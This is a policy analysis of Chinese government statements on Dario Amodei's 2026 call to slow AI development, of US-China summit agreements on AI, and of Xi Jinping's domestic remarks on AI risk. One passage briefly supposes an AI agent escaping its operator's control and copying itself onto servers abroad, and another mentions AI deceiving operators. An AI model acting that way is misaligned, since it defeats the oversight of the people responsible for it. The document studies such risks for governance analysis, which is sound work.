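On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Amodei warned that without a slowdown, swarms of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months, Castillo and Chan reported.

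Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad. He also wanted action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a more capable one.

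The two halves of the essay are consistent from an American point of view. If American companies are twelve months ahead, they can spend six months on safety and still lead, and if chip controls extend the lead to eighteen months, they can spend another six. To Beijing, the same plan looks like a way to hold China back while Americans decide how to use the time. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

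### "Threat narratives" on 14 September

The following Monday, a Reuters reporter asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun to comment on the executives' call for a slowdown and Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would put American national security at risk. Guo called for "open and inclusive development of AI" and said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would harm global governance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). He did not mention slowing down, chips or any danger from AI.

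The Chinese phrase, *sanbo gezhong weixie xushi* ("spreading all kinds of threat narratives"), is less clearly a dismissal of warnings about AI than the English "fear-mongering", because the threat could be either AI or China. Guo was either dismissing dangers of AI that Xi had named in July or defending China against an accusation without addressing the slowdown.

Chinese state media did not agree on which it was:

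- The state broadcaster CCTV described the question as being about American AI companies that call China's AI development a threat to the United States. Its report, which Yicai carried, did not mention a slowdown.
- The English report, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), presented the answer as a reply to calls for slowing AI and left out the claim about China.
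- Xinhua's first report in Russian had "narratives about threats from artificial intelligence" in the headline. About six hours later, a second Russian version changed this to "fear-mongering" and added Amodei's claim about China.
- Xinhua's Chinese report put "AI threat narratives" in its headline, which is as ambiguous in Chinese as in English, but printed the whole question.

Guo was probably thinking mainly of China. The next day he himself warned about loss of control, which would have been odd if he considered such warnings harmful. Chinese officials and party media also tend to use "narrative" for accusations against their country. In June, People's Daily Online complained in *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026) of "false narratives" that it said American companies and politicians used to smear China's AI industry, and in December Mao Ning objected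 to the "so-called 'Chinese spy' narrative". The ministry had also already opposed "smears against China" earlier in September, according to a Global Times headline, in connection with an Anthropic report on alleged China-linked activities.

But "all kinds of" threat narratives is broad enough to include predictions of an AI catastrophe, and the ministry's translators chose an English word that many people apply to such predictions. They could have written "China threat" to rule out that reading. Global Times encouraged that reading two days later, when *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) described Guo's answer as a response to the "slow down" narrative.

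The news site Semafor's headline on the day of the briefing, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), went further by treating the position as a refusal. Guo had shown no interest in slowing down, but he had not rejected the idea. He had opened the briefing with an account of Xi's weekend at the BRICS summit of large emerging economies in New Delhi, where Xi had proposed an initiative on open-source AI. "Open and inclusive development" was therefore already the message of the week, regardless of what Amodei had written.

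### The "Cold War playbook"

Global Times replied before the ministry did, in an editorial on Sunday 13 September. The editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report. Although it was the most hostile reply, it accepted Amodei's premise that AI could be dangerous, and argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

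Chinese researchers developed the argument in the paper's news pages. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, pointed out that Amodei said he needed China's cooperation but also asked for restrictions to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms industry expert whom Qi quoted, doubted that the slowdown would happen, saying "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

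Ma's objection is an argument for verification, since inspectors could find out whether a company had kept running. Xiang's objection is harder to answer because Amodei did ask for both things. Neither man said that China should refuse a slowdown that bound everyone equally. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Qi that major economies needed to coordinate on AI. But the paper chose these experts, and none of them speaks for the government.

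Stan, citing Global Times, attributed a similar attack to the commerce ministry. According to that account, the ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Castillo and Chan instead reported the ministry's response to an accusation made a few days before the essay appeared, when the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. The ministry called that accusation groundless and said that the United States was pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry.

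Castillo and Chan's version is more plausible. The quotation is about "the US", which fits a statement by American agencies better than an essay by a private citizen. Stan also thought it strange that a ministry would treat a blog post as White House policy. The ministry may have commented on both. Unless it did, no Chinese ministry used the Cold War language that some foreign headlines attributed to "Beijing".

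### A second answer on 15 September

After the briefing on 15 September, Bloomberg asked the Foreign Ministry to "clarify and elaborate" on Guo's answer, and to say how China assessed the risks of AI, including its use for making biological weapons. Because the question came after the briefing, officials had time to work on the wording of Guo's reply, which the ministry added to the end of the transcript.

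In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), Guo says that the speed of AI makes it "all the more important" to strengthen safeguards against loss of control. He says that China takes AI's inherent and secondary risks seriously, gives equal emphasis to development and security, and keeps improving its laws and ethical rules. He also mentions the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, guidance on AI risks that Chinese authorities published the day before.

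This answer is at level 2 on the scale of restraint, because it names dangers and points to regulation at home. Guo spoke only of preventing "abuse and misuse" and did not mention biological weapons, although the question gave him an easy opportunity to reach level 3. China already belongs to the treaty that bans those weapons, so he could have offered to negotiate a ban on using AI to develop them without giving up anything China admits to wanting.

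In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo says that no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own. This comes close to an opinion on the slowdown itself. Amodei had addressed his appeal to companies, so Guo could be politely saying that a voluntary pause by a few American firms would not work.

The Chinese text, which Yicai published in full, refers to *gebie* countries or companies. *Gebie* can mean "individual" but also "a very few". If Guo meant the second, he was also sceptical of solutions that only a handful of governments had worked out, which might include a deal between Washington and Beijing. But Chinese diplomats often use "*gebie* countries" as a veiled reference to the United States, so he may just have been telling Washington not to write the rules alone.

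A week later, two days before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington, a Sky News reporter asked whether China thought American proposals on AI were in good faith or aimed to "curtail China's AI rise". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 22, 2026* (2026) records that Guo referred the reporter to the "competent authorities". When the reporter tried again, Guo replied that China had made its position clear many times and repeated the line about open and inclusive development, without naming any risk or limit.

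### Mao Ning's answer on 8 December

Amodei returned to the subject late on Sunday 6 December in a post on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that both should join a global, verifiable pause that included China. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, called this a "verifiable global freeze". Amodei thought the chance of China joining was "very low" but that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

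Amodei did not expect even an agreed pause to last long. Anadolu's *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, "Çin de dahil olursa" yapay zekada duraklamayı destekleyebileceğini belirtti* (2026) reports that he thought it more realistic to slow AI globally through a combination of efforts, and that he credited export controls with having already slowed China. The other efforts included a crackdown on distillation and better security at laboratories, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Amodei hoped the combined efforts would allow at least one or two more years for safety work. He also said Beijing might choose to slow AI because the technology could threaten the Communist Party's rule.

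Two days later Bloomberg's reporter raised part of this with Mao Ning, asking, according to the English transcript, whether China would be "willing to agree to a coordinated decision" to slow AI development. Mao said the ministry had noted the remarks. She called for AI that benefits people, well-judged regulation, prompt safeguards against loss of control, and "true multilateralism". She also backed "in-depth exchanges and practical cooperation" on AI safety at the UN and in other multilateral forums.

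She neither accepted nor refused a slowdown, and did not use the words "slow", "pace" or "pause". She also did not say that China would discuss a slowdown at the UN. A diplomat who wanted to put one on the agenda there could still quote her, because AI safety is a broad enough subject to include it, but a meeting about labels for deepfakes would also fit what she said.

Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026) summarised Mao's friendly December answer as Beijing agreeing with calls to keep AI safe and under control. That is roughly what she said, but the summary places her agreement directly after Amodei's call for a pause or slowdown, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that she had supported it. In September, a headline had similarly presented a hostile answer as a rejection.

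Mao's answer is at level 2, but only just. She called for regulation and safeguards without mentioning any that China has or plans.

### How much of it was new

In the official English transcript, about 70 of the 90 words in Mao's answer repeat Guo's answer of 15 September. Her longest sentence is identical to one of his, except that she omitted his opening clause about the speed of AI and the words "all the more". Both spokespersons drew on Xi's speech in July. The table compares the Chinese text of all three.

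| Subject | Xi, July | Guo, 15 September | Mao, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI | The faster it advances, the more people must do | Same | Left out |
| Loss of control | Improve safeguards more promptly | Same | Improve safeguards promptly |
| Regulation | Judge its degree more precisely | Same | Judge its degree precisely |
| Types of risk | Inherent and secondary | Same | Left out |
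| Development and security | Equal weight | Same | Left out |
| Aim | Safe, reliable, controllable AI | Same | Same |
| Global framework | Built on consensus | Same | Same |
| United Nations | Important role | Main channel | One of several multilateral platforms |

The spokespersons followed Xi's wording closely, but someone who reads only English could miss this because the ministry's translators did not reuse the official English of his speech. Almost the same Chinese words became "refine measures" in the English text of Xi's speech, as MIRI quotes it, and "promptly strengthen safeguards" in the spokespersons' answers, which makes the answers look like a new statement.

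Asked about the speed of AI development, Mao left out the only phrase that addressed it. Had she kept it, a reporter could have asked what happens if the safeguards fall behind. Her version calls for safeguards however fast AI develops. She may only have been shortening a written answer to say aloud, since she also dropped the reference to equal weight for development and security, which favours growth.

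Mao's main addition was an offer of exchanges and practical cooperation on AI safety, which was slightly more specific about the subject than Guo's September promise to take part responsibly in multilateral governance. Her phrase "other multilateral platforms" is also broader than Guo's "main channel" and would cover BRICS or China's own organisation, WAICO. Diplomats could have written all of this without asking the leadership for a decision.

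### Why the tone changed

The ministry's last answer sounded more receptive to a slowdown than its first, probably because the questions had changed. Most of the shift came between 14 and 15 September, and Chinese policy is unlikely to have changed overnight. Reuters's question on 14 September included the claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States, and Guo responded with an attack. When Bloomberg left out that claim the next day, he discussed safeguards.

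Bloomberg's question in December also left out chip controls, although Amodei still supported them. If the reporter had asked whether China would slow down while the United States kept restricting its access to chips, Mao might well have sounded like Guo on 14 September. Her mild tone is therefore poor evidence that Beijing had come to see Amodei's proposal as fair.

Amodei had described China in September as a danger to guard against. In the December question, it was instead a country whose consent everyone needed for a slowdown, so an angry answer would have made Beijing look like the obstacle.

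Diplomatic timing probably also mattered. Guo had passed up the chance to complain about containment on 22 September, just before the summit in Washington, and by December the two governments had agreed to hold official talks on AI. The September and December answers differ in too many ways to tell these explanations apart, but none of them requires China to have changed its position on the pace of AI development.

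### What a non-answer reveals

The Foreign Ministry did not endorse a slowdown, but this is very weak evidence that China's leaders would reject one. A spokesperson cannot announce a policy that the leadership has not adopted. Even if the Politburo had secretly decided to accept a slowdown, it would hardly have let Mao reveal this in reply to a question about a company executive's post. No government had made China an offer, either. In September Trump had dismissed the calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson had ruled out a moratorium because China would gain.

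The lack of a refusal is slightly more informative, because the ministry often refuses things bluntly. In the briefing on 15 September, Guo said of a Philippine law on maritime zones that China "firmly opposes it and will never accept it". Mao gave a gentler refusal in the same briefing as her answer on AI. Asked about the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which China has not joined, she agreed with its ultimate goal but said that disarmament must go step by step and take account of "the reality of international security". She could have answered the AI question in the same way, by supporting a slowdown in principle but saying that the conditions were not ripe.

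The lack of a public refusal is stronger evidence that China is open to a slowdown if an unwilling government would be likely to refuse publicly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener initially puts the chance that China is open at 30 per cent, and that an open government would refuse 5 per cent of the time. Hearing no refusal raises that chance to about 40 per cent if an unwilling government would refuse 40 per cent of the time, but only to about 31 per cent if it would refuse 10 per cent of the time.

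The second case seems closer to the truth. A refusal would have proved Amodei right about the "very low" chance of China joining, and given Americans who oppose a slowdown their best argument. It would also have conflicted with Xi's warnings about loss of control. Not answering had no downside for Beijing and kept every option open, including never slowing down.

Mao also did not say what China would want in return for slowing down. The obvious demand would be the removal of American chip controls, and a government that wanted to bargain in public could have mentioned it. Chinese officials may not have wanted a bargain, or they may have preferred to raise the demand privately in the talks with Washington.

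## Xi Jinping's AI talks with Donald Trump in Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, at the White House on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Unlike the audience at a conference in Shanghai, Trump could have accepted an offer to limit AI on behalf of the United States, the other leading AI power. The two governments agreed to talk about AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. An American official also announced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither government has published it.

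### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Official talks on AI between China and the United States began under Joe Biden. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun Chenghao, 2026) describes a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024 about AI's risks and global governance. On 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts.

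The Lima statement is at level 3 on the scale of restraint, because it rules out one use of AI by agreement. China probably gave up very little by agreeing to it. Neither government was known to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch, and neither had to let the other inspect its command systems. The statement also left both countries free to build more capable models. But it shows that Xi will accept a narrow limit jointly with the United States when both sides already want it.

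The Geneva talks had no successor for two years. Shortly before the Washington summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in Foreign Policy that this was worrying at a time when accidents with frontier systems were becoming more common. Xiao wanted new talks to manage shared risks, build technical confidence and stop competition from leading to a crisis, all of which governments could do without slowing AI development.

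The Beijing summit restarted the AI talks. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had asked whether the meeting could move beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. The summit produced only an agreement to talk and set no limits on AI.

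### Washington, 24 September

On the day of the White House talks, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted this as continued opposition to guardrails, though out of context it could be read as a call to freeze the technology. The article's interpretation fits his other remarks that month about winning the AI race.

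Xi sounded more open to limits. "We have both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good," he said, and to ensure that its development is "always under human control". His mention of responsibility supports caution, but his claim of capability is at odds with the usual argument for a slowdown, that nobody yet knows how to control much more powerful systems. He may have meant only that the two governments have the power to make rules.

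The Chinese readouts of the talks that followed do not include this sentence. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which sounds like a complaint about American technology controls. He then proposes that they continue the dialogue and prevent misuse together, and says that AI "must be kept under human control". Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) translates the last point as "the two sides should maintain human control over AI technologies". The Chinese text doesn't say who should maintain control, so Xinhua's translator added the joint duty.

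The American account is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table compares the Chinese texts with the fact sheet's passage on AI, which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes.

| Subject | Chinese texts | American fact sheet | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Next round in November | Next exchange by November | Both |
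| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed | Both |
| Name of the technology | "AI" | Leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | American only |
| Human control | Xi calls for it | – | Chinese only |
| Preventing misuse together | Xi proposes it | – | Chinese only |
| Trump's view of AI | It bears on humanity's future and calls for more cooperation | – | Chinese only |

Xi asked for human control of AI, but neither government listed it among the things they had agreed. Trump also came across as more cooperative in the Chinese texts than in what he had posted that morning.

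China confirmed the dialogue and the channel within hours, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), so they are the firmest results of the year's talks. Xinhua did not use "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the two governments probably meant the same channel. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and if the channel were restricted to incidents with such systems, there might be nothing to report.

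### What the incident channel can do

If an AI agent escaped its operator's control in one country and began copying itself onto servers in the other, a government with a working channel could warn its rival. The rival could then disconnect the servers and would be less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the idea to the Cold War "red telephone". The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 made a war by misunderstanding less likely, but it did not limit either side's weapons.

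Berkowitz also says it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security before the summit took place. Until the governments agree on a definition, either can decide that an embarrassing accident doesn't count.

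Using the channel would expose China more than setting it up did, because a government that reports an accident also reveals what its systems can do and how they fail. A Chinese warning about a Chinese model would therefore be stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions than the agreement is. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed a promise, made at the same summit, to speed up work on military crisis communications.

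The White House made clear that the dialogue was not a step towards regulation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reported. China had been asking for global governance since 2023. Xi accepted the dialogue even though the Americans had excluded his main demand, perhaps because he valued the talks themselves or expected to raise the demand again elsewhere.

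### Shenzhen, 19 November

Xi and Trump met again during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

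This readout devoted less space to AI than the one in September, which had a separate paragraph on it. Xinhua's Chinese version has one sentence on AI, at the end of a paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs and online fraud. That sentence is slightly stronger than the September text, however. In Washington, Xi said that the two sides *can* (*keyi*) continue their dialogue, and in Shenzhen that they *should* (*yingdang*) coordinate. The stated danger also broadened from "misuse" to "safety risks" (*anquan* again), which can include a system that goes wrong without anyone misusing it.

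Xi did not say what the two countries should coordinate. Coordination could in principle include the pace of AI development, but agreeing on a common list of dangerous capabilities would also satisfy his request.

American officials reported more agreement than the Chinese text contains. BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders had agreed to establish such guardrails. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), attributed the claim to Trump but quoted him as saying "joint guardrails", and added that he gave no details. "Minimum" suggests a low standard, whereas "joint" means only that both countries would have the same rules. Trump could support either and still reject global regulation, since two governments can agree on a few rules without creating an international regulator.

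| Subject | Chinese readout (written) | American accounts (spoken) | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination on AI safety risks; human control of all AI | Xi calls for both | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reports a narrower agreement, on military decisions | Chinese only |
| Guardrails | – | Trump reports that both sides agreed on them | American only |
| Humans in military decisions | – | Bessent reports that both leaders agreed | American only |
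| "Super intelligence" | Trump proposes cooperation on it, as well as on farm goods and energy | Trump reports a shared interest in it | Both |

The Chinese readout uses *chaoji zhineng* ("super intelligence") only for Trump's remarks. Xi still says "artificial intelligence" eight weeks after the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to drop that term. The shorter English version of the readout leaves out Trump's proposal.

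The Chinese readout also does not mention the dialogue that was due by November. Yonhap had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might be the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the dialogue's first results were one published sentence from Xi and some unpublished guardrails. The two sides agreed to write an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include something on AI.

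### Bessent's account of a military agreement

The day after the meeting, Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report). This was the most specific limit of the year. Voice of America noted later in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added that neither side had explained how it would work.

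Bessent's record on earlier talks gives some reason to believe him. He first announced the AI dialogue in May, and Guo confirmed it afterwards, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development* reported. He also led the American work on the incident channel, which China confirmed in September. His account is also plausible because Xi had already accepted in Lima that humans should control nuclear decisions, and China's ambassador had told the Security Council in 2023 that machines must not kill autonomously.

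The dispute over "super intelligence" is a reason for doubt, because the White House announced an agreement that Chinese officials then did not follow. Bessent may also have turned Xi's general sentence about human control into a specific pledge on military AI. If Xi said AI must always stay under human control and Trump agreed that this should apply to armies, an American could honestly call that an agreement even if a Chinese official saw nothing new to record.

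The leaders probably did say something of this kind to each other, but that is far from a public Chinese commitment. Godwin and Miller advise caution with remarks that only foreign journalists have reported, and remarks that reached those journalists through a foreign finance minister call for even more. China did not put the agreement in writing, but this is only weak evidence that it backed away, because the White House did not either.

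Bessent's wording also leaves the scope of the limit unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The broader version would bar a drone from choosing to attack a truck without a person's involvement, while the narrower one would allow it as long as a person had approved the operation.

"Involved" is also a weak word. A commander who spends a minute approving a list of a thousand targets picked by an AI system is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The Lima statement instead required human control over one clearly defined decision, the use of nuclear weapons.

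If China confirmed Bessent's account, the 2026 talks would have covered a wider range of decisions than those in Lima, but would not have required more human involvement. The result would be at level 3, the same as in 2024. Without that confirmation, the 2026 talks fell short of Lima, where both governments published the same commitment on nuclear weapons. The Chinese readouts from Washington and Shenzhen do not repeat that commitment.

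Even if confirmed, the agreement would not cover the pace of AI development. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and argued in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Was Xi's position cheap?

Xi's own statements in Washington and Shenzhen barely reach level 2, because he called for human control without mentioning any rule that would secure it. This carried little risk for him while Trump was refusing limits, since nobody was going to ask Xi to sign such a rule.

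The invented states from the first section show why. An unwilling state came out 4 units ahead by giving a speech about AI risk, and lost 20 units from a limit it had to keep. Suppose the state offers a limit in its speech. If the other side has a 50 per cent chance of accepting, the average loss from the offer is 10 units, so the state ends up 6 behind and does better to stay quiet. If the chance is 5 per cent, the average loss is only 1 unit, and the state comes out 3 ahead. An unwilling state gains from making the offer whenever the chance of acceptance is below 20 per cent.

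In September, Trump was very unlikely to accept a limit on frontier AI, so even an explicit Chinese offer to slow down would have been weak evidence that China was willing to. Xi made no such offer, although it would have let him present the United States as the only obstacle to a safer world.

Xi may have been protecting the rest of the summit, where he wanted progress on trade and Taiwan. Publicly asking Trump for something Trump had just rejected would not have helped. Xi may also have worried that American supporters of a slowdown could campaign on an offer after the meeting, or that a later president could accept it. A government ready to slow down would have welcomed both, so this second explanation would count against Chinese willingness. The published record doesn't show which consideration mattered more.

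Limits on military AI are a better test because the Americans appear to have been willing to accept them. If Bessent is right, Xi agreed to a limit the Americans also wanted, and his agreement had a real chance of binding him. China could show it meant this by publishing one sentence, as it did after Lima. The presidents' next chance to put the limit in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

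## What Chinese leaders say about AI at home

Xi Jinping has warned Chinese officials about the risks of AI, and some of the safety language in his July 2026 WAIC speech comes from a party meeting almost fifteen months earlier. But planners in Beijing also set numerical targets for spreading AI, and the main plan for doing so has no comparable target for safety. This record partly supports the common suspicion that Chinese leaders warn foreigners about risk and talk to their own officials about growth, in which case foreigners could learn very little from the warnings.

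### Xi and the Politburo, April 2025

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures, and Xi then gives a speech. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the sessions as two-hour meetings on subjects Xi considers a priority. The session on 25 April 2025 was the first on AI since October 2018.

The government published only a readout, which CSET translated from Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi's speech takes up six paragraphs. The first four are about development: China's progress and its gaps, breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software, the use of AI in industry, and government support through taxes, procurement and education. The fifth is about risk, and the sixth is about international cooperation.

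In the fifth paragraph, Xi says that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunity, but he does not name a specific danger. He wants faster work on laws and ethical rules, and systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The Chinese readout describes these three systems in the same words as Xi's WAIC speech, so this part of his message to foreigners dates from April 2025 or earlier.

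Xi also reused most of the sentence around it, with one change. He told the Politburo to "speed up" writing and improving AI rules. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), the WAIC speech, he told foreign listeners that China was "continuously improving" them.

Xi's instruction to hurry also casts doubt on Ding Xuexiang's statement at Davos in January that China "has put in place robust regulatory systems". Ding is a member of the Politburo, so Xi was addressing him too. If the leadership had been fully confident in those systems in January, Xi would have had less reason to ask for better ones in April.

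Xi spoke more competitively about AI development at home than at international forums. He told the Politburo how China could "win superiority" in AI, in CSET's translation, or "gain an advantage", in a milder one by the think tank CSIS. At WAIC, he said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not one country's solo. The April readout also uses *kekong*, "controllable", in two senses. Xi asks for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, independent of foreign suppliers, and later for AI itself to be controllable.

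The readout does not summarise Zheng Nanning's lecture to the Politburo, so outsiders don't know whether it included the warning about self-improving AI that he gave at WAIC three months later.

### A warning in January, published in June

Xi went further at another study session, on "future industries", on 30 January 2026. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui, who had raised the misuse of AI for weapons at WAIC in 2025. In the full Chinese text of the speech, Xi tells officials to prepare for "new types of risk", listing *jishu shikong* ("technology getting out of control") first, followed by ethical lapses and the misuse of data. He asks again for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

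This was five and a half months before Xi used the word *shikong* about AI in Shanghai. Nobody outside the party could have known about the remarks at the time, because the readout published the next day replaced the three dangers and the three systems with an instruction to "guard against related risks". The party journal Qiushi published the full speech only on 1 June. CGTN (2026), China's international broadcaster, had announced its publication in English the day before.

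Li Qiang warned in Dalian about "losing control of technology" three weeks after Xi's phrase became public, so he was probably repeating an approved line.

The January warning is limited evidence about AI. Xi never says "artificial intelligence" in the speech. The industries he lists include embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines), but also quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. An official hearing the phrase could have thought of an engineered microbe as easily as an AI agent. The warning also comes in the last of five points, in a sentence that ends with the need for a good environment for innovation.

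Xi seems to have used the word *shikong* at home before he used it abroad. But Zhang Jun and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had already raised the broader idea of human control with foreign audiences in 2023.

In January, Xi said that officials must "grasp the right pace of development" (*Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, 2026, English translation). By this he meant starting with the easier and nearer projects and taking account of how mature each technology is. He wanted to stop local governments from "following the trend" and "burning money", but he also called for "extraordinary measures" to end China's dependence on foreign technology in key fields. He did not suggest that any technology should advance more slowly because it is dangerous.

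So when Xi talks to officials about following trends, he is worried about waste. That makes it more likely that Ding's promise at Davos not to "blindly follow others' practices" was about economics.

### The scientists and the party journal

On 8 July 2026, nine days before WAIC, Xi addressed about 4,300 people at a national science and technology conference in Beijing. He made six points, mostly about organising research, training young scientists and spending money well. He praised the growth of China's research spending, which had averaged 10 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, and repeated the goal of making China a science and technology power by 2035. He listed AI first among the frontier fields that need major national projects.

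The sixth point of Xi's agenda was ethics and security. Xi says that as AI and other frontier technologies spread faster, their "double-edged sword" effect is "becoming increasingly apparent" (translated in Tracking People's Daily, *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*). He wants ethical standards for AI and the life sciences, better risk assessment, and stronger protection for critical facilities, but gives no deadline.

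The research firm Trivium China argued in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) that Xi's tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". This probably overstates the change. Xi had already told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI *brings* unprecedented risks. The metaphor of a double-edged sword also implies that AI is useful as well as dangerous, and Li had already used it at Davos in 2024.

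The full text of Xi's speech in Hubei Daily (2026) does not mention loss of control. This supports the suspicion that such warnings are for foreigners, because he was speaking to the people best able to do something about it, and he used the phrase at an international conference the following week. But the earlier event was not purely domestic, since Xi welcomed foreign academicians at the start, and it covered all of science, from Moon landings to crop breeding.

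Hubei Daily also printed the official summary of the speech, which omits the double-edged sword comparison and does not mention AI in the passage on security. The January readout omitted a warning in the same way. Editors also cut specifics about growth, such as the "extraordinary measures", so they probably weren't trying to hide the dangers. But anyone who judges domestic speeches by their readouts will underestimate how much leaders say about risk, and only a readout is available for the April 2025 session.

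The party's theorists were also writing about control that month. *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("Let technology always remain a tool of humans") appeared online in Qiushi on 15 July under the pen name Wen Ping. Wen's main fear is that people will give up their own judgement to algorithms. Wen writes that if AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, and the public can neither understand nor question it, people become "data nodes and objects of computation". Wen cites Marx, who saw machines as extensions of human powers, and Confucius, who taught that a gentleman is not a utensil.

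Wen argues that people can lose control of AI even when it works exactly as intended. For example, an algorithm that allocates jobs efficiently would still be a problem if nobody could challenge it. Wen does not discuss AI that deceives its operators or copies itself, which is what many foreign researchers mean by loss of control. Wen proposes laws, ethics reviews from research to use, accountability for companies, and public education. Wen does not propose slowing development, and insists that the essay does not oppose technology.

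Wen writes that the more powerful the technology, the more promptly institutional norms must keep pace. The sentence closely resembles one in Xi's WAIC speech two days later, which used the same "the more, the more" pattern to link AI's speed to the measures against loss of control. Wen may have seen a draft, or both may have drawn on the same internal guidance. Either way, the party was giving domestic readers a similar argument at about the same time. However, an essay under a pen name has much less authority than a speech by Xi, and it does not prove that the leadership shares Wen's fears.

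### Xi's words at home and abroad

| | Politburo, April 2025 | Politburo, January 2026 | Scientists, 8 July 2026 | WAIC, 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI | Future industries | All of science | AI |
| Place of risk | Fifth of six paragraphs | Last of five points | Last of six points | Second of four observations |
| Dangers | "Unprecedented risks" | Loss of control, ethical lapses, misuse of data | "Double-edged sword" | Inherent and secondary risks, misuse, loss of control |
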